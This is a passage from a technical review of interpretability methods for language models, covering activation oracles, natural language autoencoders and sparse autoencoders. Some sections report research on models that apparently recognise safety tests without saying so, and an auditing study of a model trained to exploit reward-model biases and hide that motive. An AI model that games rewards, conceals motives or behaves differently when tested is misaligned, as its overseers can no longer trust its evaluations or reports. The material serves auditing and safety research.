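Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the J-space to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The comparison is based on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised brain processes run unconsciously and in parallel, and that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processes. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has similar functions,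 but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, see many parallels but also important differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way, and the first draft of the Anthropic paper had not shown this for the J-space. The estimate of 25 active directions was well above the three or four items that human working memory is usually thought to hold. A transformer also lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain's workspace.

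In further experiments run in reply, the Anthropic team gave the model a blend of two country names in place of one. In early layers the activation followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the model's depth onward it switched sharply to one country or the other. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, J-lens readings contained only about six of them at a time. These results weaken the first two objections. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that depth and repeated token generation may partly make up for the missing feedback loops.

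Patrick Butlin and three co-authors raise a more basic problem in the same commentary. They accept that some of the model's representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form one unified system. The J-lens picks out directions that affect the output, so it is less surprising that those directions are influential in general, and each might work through a separate mechanism. They also consider the inference from this kind of access to subjective experience highly uncertain.

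Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the main findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results compelling and has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. On some prompts in Qwen, however, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence that the concept comes first may not hold for every model and prompt. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

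### Patchscopes and Activation Oracles

A list of tokens cannot easily express an idea such as "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues proposed in 2024, has a language model put an activation into words. Researchers write a prompt with a placeholder, such as "Paris: a city in France. Einstein: a physicist. x:", and replace the vector at "x" with the activation they want to explain. The model then continues the text as though the activation had come from a word. If the activation came from the Dallas prompt, the continuation might be "a state in the US".

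This method needs no training, but it is unreliable, partly because a model's early layers don't normally receive vectors from its middle layers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note that training a model for the task works substantially better (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle receives activations in place of some of its input tokens, followed by a question such as "What language is this text in?". It learns from three kinds of data:

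- Conversations in which an earlier instruction determines some property of the assistant's replies, with questions and answers about that property. This dataset is called LatentQA.
- Classification tasks with two possible answers.
- Ordinary web text, from which the oracle predicts the tokens before or after the activations. This part needs no labels.

The tests used tasks very different from the training data. Even oracles with narrow training often generalised well, and adding more kinds of data consistently improved their performance. One test used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which it had to give hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the game's goal and the secret word.

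The oracle may have succeeded because the activation contained the secret word, or because the oracle recovered nearby hints such as "leaves" and "trunk" from the activation and guessed the answer from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and considers it a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. As with probes, researchers should therefore compare the oracle with an ordinary language model that reads the surrounding text. The paper also finds faults in two of the three kinds of training data. It recommends training on better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and positions at once.

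The question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, or NLAs, need no question. They consist of two language models, one that describes an activation and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Each training step works as follows:

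1. The software takes an activation $h$ from a middle-to-late layer of the model under study and scales it to length 1.
2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which $h$ replaces one token. It writes an explanation $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces a vector $\hat h$.
4. The explanation earns a reward based on $-\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, so a more accurate reconstruction scores higher. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that earn high rewards, while ordinary regression training improves the reconstructor.

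The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, but the untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each. The verbalizer first learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions.

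Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The initial training on descriptions reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

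They tested NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they could predict what information an activation should contain. On all five tasks, the explanations became more informative during training, though some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 score on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%. The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tasks despite having the lowest FVE, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing different models. A language model that read the original text would probably have scored highly on every task, so the tests don't show that reading activations is better than reading the text.

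The case studies are stronger evidence that NLAs are useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model began writing in it, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

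In another case, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the results as a steering vector. At sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

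NLAs take far more computation than any of the lenses. Training one for Gemma 3 27B by reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs. At 500 tokens per explanation, describing every position in a 10,000-token conversation requires generating 5 million tokens. The training code and several trained NLAs for open models are public.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves differently. To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any explanation referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16% of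 responses were flagged on a test of destructive coding and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The model's belief cannot be observed, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Steering the model towards representing a test raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

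These checks support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. If each of a response's 50 explanations had a 0.1% chance of being flagged wrongly, and errors were independent, 4.9% of responses would be flagged by accident. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage and even explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

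### An auditing test with a hidden motive

To test whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive they already knew. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

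Anthropic reports that agents with no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The success rate with an NLA is still low, and the NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual behaviours. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the fictional study, text search worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they looked mainly at the later stages of training, and an NLA raised their success rate.

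The verbalizer in this experiment began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained information about the fictional study. When an explanation mentioned reward-model biases, it may have drawn on the activation or on the verbalizer's weights. Either source is useful to an auditor, but only information from the activation would show what the model was representing when it answered. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

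The choice of layer also matters. Explanations from NLAs trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, while those from NLAs trained on activations just before the midpoint mentioned both. The J-lens may provide similar clues with much less compute. In a model trained with the same hidden motive, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 tokens at the start of ordinary answers. Neither word appeared there in a version of the model without the motive.

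### Accurate reconstruction and false descriptions

The reward does not require explanations to be readable. The verbalizer could write "xq7" for Texas and still earn a high reward if the reconstructor learned the code. Something similar happened in early experiments without the initial training on descriptions, where some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. Longer training could still produce a code, and the writing got steadily worse during training.

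The reward doesn't require the text to be true either. An explanation of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Such a claim can still help the reconstructor because it points to the right topic. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it "substantial".

They found three signs that a claim is more likely to be true. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more accurate than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

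All three results concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it, but reading the text can't verify a claim that the model "is planning to mislead the grader". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible motive from the topic of the conversation even if the activation held no information about one. It receives only a single activation, not the full text, which limits such inference but doesn't rule it out.

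An NLA could also achieve a high FVE while missing the part of an activation that most influences the model's reasoning. That part, the J-space part, accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so an explanation that accounts for 80% could omit it entirely. The model may be unable to put other information into words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

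## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation as a sum of directions, each with a strength. Researchers then have to work out what each direction stands for, whereas Natural Language Autoencoders describe an activation in sentences, some of which are false. SAEs are trained without labels, so they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

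### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron might be active on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew. When it is active on a new prompt, a researcher can't tell from its value alone which of the three is responsible, and ablating it would affect all three.

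The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out in 2022. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put it, an activation $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions $f_j$:

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j.$$

There are many more directions than dimensions, and on any one text almost all the weights $a_j$ are zero.

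Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The second neuron then has a value of 1 when only the second concept is present at strength 1, and 0.8 when only the third is. Because the directions overlap, a later layer that measures the first concept by taking a dot product with (1, 0) gets 0.6 instead of 0 when only the third is present.

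These errors matter less if concepts rarely occur together, and they shrink as dimensions are added. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A model could therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, with small errors. Not everyone accepts this account of polysemantic neurons, and a later section covers the argument that superposition was misdiagnosed.

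### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to recover the feature directions from a large sample of activations. Its encoder computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature, and its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training minimises

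$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most strengths to zero. Training usually keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, halving all the strengths and doubling the lengths of all the directions would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Of the three directions above, (1, 0) and (0, 1) together rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The direction (0.6, 0.8) alone also rebuilds it exactly, with a strength of 2.0. Neither solution has any reconstruction error, so the loss is just the sparsity penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.28 for the two features and 0.20 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature. Penalizing total strength therefore builds in an assumption about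 how the model works. If the first two concepts were both present, the SAE's active feature would represent the wrong concept.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the third feature has strength $z$, the loss is $(2 - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which is lowest at $z = 1.95$.

### Which activations, how many features and how sparse

Researchers can train SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs or attention outputs, usually one layer at a time. The training text should resemble the text under study. For chat models, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that training on the model's own replies made the features better at detecting harmful requests. Briefly retraining an existing SAE on such replies worked about as well as training a new one from scratch.

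The number of features, or width, is typically many times the number of dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many for Gemma 2 2B, which gives 73,728 features and about 340 million weights. Training on 500 million tokens took roughly 12 hours on one A100 GPU.

Much less data may be enough. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that many scores had nearly levelled off after 50 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, raising the number of randomly chosen tokens from 5 million to 50 million improved a measure of reconstruction only from 0.972 to 0.977.

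That measure, loss recovered, shows how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the score is 0.95, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by a fifth. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss so much that a high score is easy to reach.

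Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. Lower values often make features easier to understand, while higher values improve reconstruction and reduce absorption, a fault described below. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Suppose that, before the activation function, three features have values of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0. ReLU keeps all three. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest, so with $K = 1$ it keeps 2.0. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can have more active features than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets any value below it to zero. If all three thresholds are 0.2, it keeps 0.3 and 2.0 unchanged.

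Training a JumpReLU SAE usually penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their strengths, which avoids the shrinkage from 2 to 1.95. The number of active features doesn't change smoothly with the thresholds, so training has to use approximate gradients.

Features that fire very often tend to be hard to interpret, but a penalty on the average number of active features doesn't specifically discourage them. One feature that fires on 10% of tokens adds 0.1 to the average, the same as ten features that each fire on 1%. Smith and colleagues added a penalty on the square of each feature's frequency, which is ten times larger for the one frequent feature than for the ten rare ones combined. This removed most of the very frequent features, with a small loss of accuracy.

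A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its features and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. For a set of group sizes $M$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert h - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. A small group can't afford a feature for every detail, so it learns general concepts, and the later features add specifics.

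### Dead, split and absorbed features

A dead feature never or almost never fires, so it wastes part of the dictionary. Counting how often each feature fires reveals the dead ones. Korznikov and colleagues call a feature dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million, and about 0.1% of the features in their fully trained SAEs met this definition. The count requires a lot of text, because a feature that fires on one token in a million on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of a million tokens.

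Splitting happens when a wider SAE uses several features for a concept that a narrower one represents with a single feature. Instead of one "Texas" feature, the wider SAE might have features for Texan cities, Texan politics and Texan sport. A group of features suggests splitting if their directions resemble the original feature's and they fire on different subsets of its examples. The finer features may be sensible, but ablating one of them no longer removes Texas from the activation.

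Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose "in Texas" has the direction (1, 0) and the details specific to Dallas have the direction (0, 1), so that the activation for Dallas is (1, 1). Reconstructing it with two features gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while using one feature along (0.71, 0.71) gives a penalty of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a "Dallas" feature that includes Texas, which leaves the "Texas" feature inactive on Dallas but still active on other Texan cities. A researcher who ablated the "Texas" feature on the Dallas prompt would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

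One can look for absorption by training an ordinary probe for the concept and inspecting the examples that the probe detects but the feature misses. If another feature with a component along the probe's direction fires on those examples, it has probably absorbed the concept. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might fire on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Absorption is less of a problem in Matryoshka SAEs, because the "Texas" feature is in a small group that has to reconstruct Dallas without the "Dallas" feature. More training can make absorption worse. In the configuration from *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* mentioned above, the score for avoiding absorption fell from 0.892 to 0.809 between 5 million and 50 million tokens.

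The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting point. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A feature that appears in just one of several runs is weak evidence about how the model represents information.

### Transcoders

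An SAE trained on an MLP's output can show which concepts the MLP added to the residual stream, but not what in its input led to them. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict its output $y$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a sparse activation function such as JumpReLU. Each transcoder feature has an input direction $e_i$, which determines when it fires, and an output direction $d_i$, which determines what it adds to the output. In the Dallas example, one feature might fire on "Texas" and "capital" and add "Austin".

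This makes it easy to follow effects between layers. With the attention weights and normalisation held fixed, the direct effect of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ through the residual stream is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i = 3$ and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also trains skip transcoders, which add a term $W_{\text{skip}}x$ to the prediction. This term handles the linear part of the MLP's behavior, so the features can represent the rest, and it improves accuracy at a given sparsity. Cross-layer transcoders let a feature read from one layer and write to several later ones. The section on tracing a computation shows how researchers use them. All transcoders only approximate the MLP, so an effect measured through one still needs to be checked in the original model.

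### SAELens and Gemma Scope 2

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. The example identifiers on the model page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* refer to a set for GPT-2 small, and loading one of these takes a single call:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
    sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")
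z = sae.encode(activations)
rebuilt = sae.decode(z)
```

The release identifies the collection, and the second identifier gives the location, here the residual stream entering the ninth layer. The activations have to come from that location and be preprocessed the same way as in training. Like a probe, an SAE trained with the old TransformerLens loader can fail on activations from another library. Comparing `rebuilt` with `activations` and counting the active features on ordinary text quickly reveals such a mismatch. This check works best without the start token.

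Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is the most comprehensive public set described here. It covers Google's open Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three sites (attention output, MLP output and residual stream) and transcoders with and without the skip term. These come in widths of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, with target L0 values of 10 and 100. Four layers of each model have more options, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. Gemma Scope 2 also includes crosscoders, which represent several layers at once, for all five models, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest.

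McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. A strong penalty on frequent features eliminated every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Each SAE for a base model has a version adapted to the chat model using the chat model's own replies. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows reuse with attribution, and anyone can browse the features on Neuronpedia without installing anything.

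If one of these models can do the task, downloading its SAEs is nearly always better than training new ones. For the Dallas prompt, for example, one could start with the 4-billion-parameter base model and a residual-stream SAE at layer 17 with an L0 of 50. Training a new SAE makes sense for a model with no public SAEs, or for specialised text that the available SAEs reconstruct poorly, but retraining the nearest available SAE is worth trying first. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE for another model may be enough if the goal is to explore a dataset rather than a particular model.

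### What SAEBench measures

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. SAEBench collects eight of these tests, which Karvonen and colleagues applied to more than 200 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs and had widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000.

On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests at an L0 between 40 and 200, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Wider SAEs reconstructed better and had more understandable features, but in most designs they separated concepts less well, probably because of feature splitting and absorption. Only Matryoshka SAEs generally separated concepts better as they got wider. Their advantage in removing unwanted associations did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the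 tested concepts poorly.

Chanin then audited the tests by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking the scores during training and running some of the tests on artificial data with known features.

| Test | What it measures | Chanin's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few features predict a labelled concept | Tracked true quality on artificial data; a later version with 113 datasets instead of 5 was the most reliable test |
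| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its language stays French | The combined score varied by only 0.2% between repeats |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description of a feature predicts when it fires | Consistent between repeats, but could not separate similar SAEs |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating gender features stops a classifier from using gender to guess profession | A perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained ones |
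| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one class's features leaves other classes alone | Scores fell as training continued when 50 or more features were ablated |

Matryoshka SAEs had scored best on both of the tests that failed this audit. The remaining evidence for them comes from sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, which Chanin did not test. Small improvements are even harder to establish. When Chanin compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, only 7 of 34 measurements showed differences that could be reliably distinguished from random variation, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction.

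### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a reliable ranking of SAEs wouldn't show that they are better than methods without SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept. Steering with SAE features worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt or steering with a difference-of-means vector.

In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose and label SAE features, which then came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. The original comparison therefore seems to have understated how well the best features can steer. But anyone with labelled examples can also compute a difference of means, which needs no SAE.

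In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing in four conditions where ordinary probes should struggle: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features might be less easily misled in these conditions. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the overall results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong enough baseline. On the MIB benchmark, covered later, SAE features were also no better than plain neurons for locating the variables in a computation.

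Smith and colleagues tested whether probes that detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B generalise in the way a safety monitor needs to. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples, some with jailbreaks added. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a dangerous instruction to be put into capital letters.

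An ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. A probe on one SAE feature could not fit the training data well. With about 20 features, SAE probes did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar data but clearly worse on new kinds of data. Adapting the SAE to chat data closed about half the gap.

The SAE's reconstruction error was small but evidently contained information that mattered for generalisation. On familiar test data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the originals, but on unfamiliar data it scored 0.048 lower.

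These and similar results led the team to give basic SAE research lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's broader move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems on which it can measure progress. The team still released Gemma Scope 2, and Smith and colleagues continue to regard SAEs as one useful tool among several.

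### Comparisons with random features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find true features. They created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, of which 20 were active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

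The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, overlap typically adds an error of about 0.45 to the measured strength of a feature whose true strength is 1. With 160 active in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the error would be about 0.26. But real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. The result still shows that an autoencoder can explain 71% of the variance while finding few of the true features.

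The experiments on real models used SAEs in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. One version had fixed random feature directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each feature direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160.

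| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

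No partly random version matched the trained SAE on every test, so the results don't show that training achieves nothing. Across all the models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned direction, about thirty times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

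### When a "reasoning feature" detects a few words

Researchers can also give a feature a name that overstates what it detects. For example, they often look for "reasoning features" by picking the features whose activations differ most between texts with step-by-step reasoning and ordinary texts. A feature picked this way might respond only to words that are common in reasoning, such as "therefore".

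*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested whether supposed reasoning features detect reasoning, using 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When a few words associated with each feature were inserted into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active. For the others, a language model wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. In a small steering experiment, changing the features barely affected benchmark results.

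Researchers can use both kinds of counterexample to check any feature before relying on its label. For a "Texas" feature, they could try "Texas toast" and a description of Dallas that never mentions the state. The next section covers methods for writing and testing labels.

### Searching for unknown concepts

The main reply to the negative results is that most of them come from a task on which SAEs have little advantage. If the concept is known and labelled examples exist, a supervised probe can learn exactly that concept, while an SAE will have found it only by chance. SAEs should be more useful when researchers don't know which concepts to look for.

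While preparing their own data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes, so the SAE helped improve the data for the linear probe that later outperformed it. They doubt that they would have noticed the problem with linear probing alone. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs, for example by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe scores highest. Discovery is therefore a plausible use for SAEs, but it needs comparisons with baselines as much as detection does.

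Searching a long conversation is also impractical with ordinary SAEs, which describe every token separately. With 128 active features per token, a reply of 351 tokens produces 44,928 feature activations, and many of them concern grammar or single words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and train an SAE on the average:

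$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t.$$

Averaging the activations over each turn cancels much of what varies from token to token and keeps what persists, such as the topic and style. Each turn then has about 128 active features, whatever its length. The activations came from running Qwen 2.5 7B on a public collection of chatbot conversations. Training the sparse autoencoder on about 1.58 million averaged turns took 1.5 hours on four H100 GPUs.

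In one of these conversations, a chatbot had wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. One of the strongest turn-averaged features was labelled as incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind, while the per-token features concerned digits and arithmetic. This label is as questionable as "reasoning", because the feature might respond to the type of puzzle, which chatbots may often get wrong, rather than to the wrong answer. A simple test would be to change the answer to the correct 88 and see whether the feature still fires.

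According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a language model compared the two descriptions of a turn and judged the one based on turn-averaged features more complete 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn from ten using only the features, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with per-token features, which often include distinctive words. Both results depend on labels written by one language model and judged by another, and neither measures whether an investigator finds more problems.

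Averaging also discards the detail needed to explain a single word. Der and colleagues therefore built a nested SAE, similar to a Matryoshka SAE, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and all of them together reconstruct each token. Its error was higher than that of an SAE trained only on turn averages (0.116 against 0.097 on averages) and that of an ordinary SAE (0.167 against 0.162 on tokens). The ordinary SAE is still the natural choice for the Dallas prompt, where one token's activation has to yield "Austin".

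## Describing what a feature or neuron does

A sparse autoencoder's features have numbers but no names. Before labeling feature 4,232 "Texas", researchers have to find out which texts activate it and how it changes the output. A single layer can have tens of thousands of features, so one language model usually writes the descriptions and another tests them.

The procedure began with neurons in May 2023. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presents descriptions by GPT-4 of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly. (The next section gives more recent scores for neurons from the company Goodfire.)

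### From activating texts to a description

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on a large, varied sample of text and save the feature's activation at every token.
2. Collect the passages that activate the feature most, then add passages from the weaker parts of its range.
3. Add near misses, which are passages with a similar meaning that don't activate it.
4. List the output tokens that the feature promotes, by multiplying its direction by the unembedding matrix.
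5. Give this evidence to a language model and ask for a short description.
6. Test the description on passages that the describing model hasn't seen.

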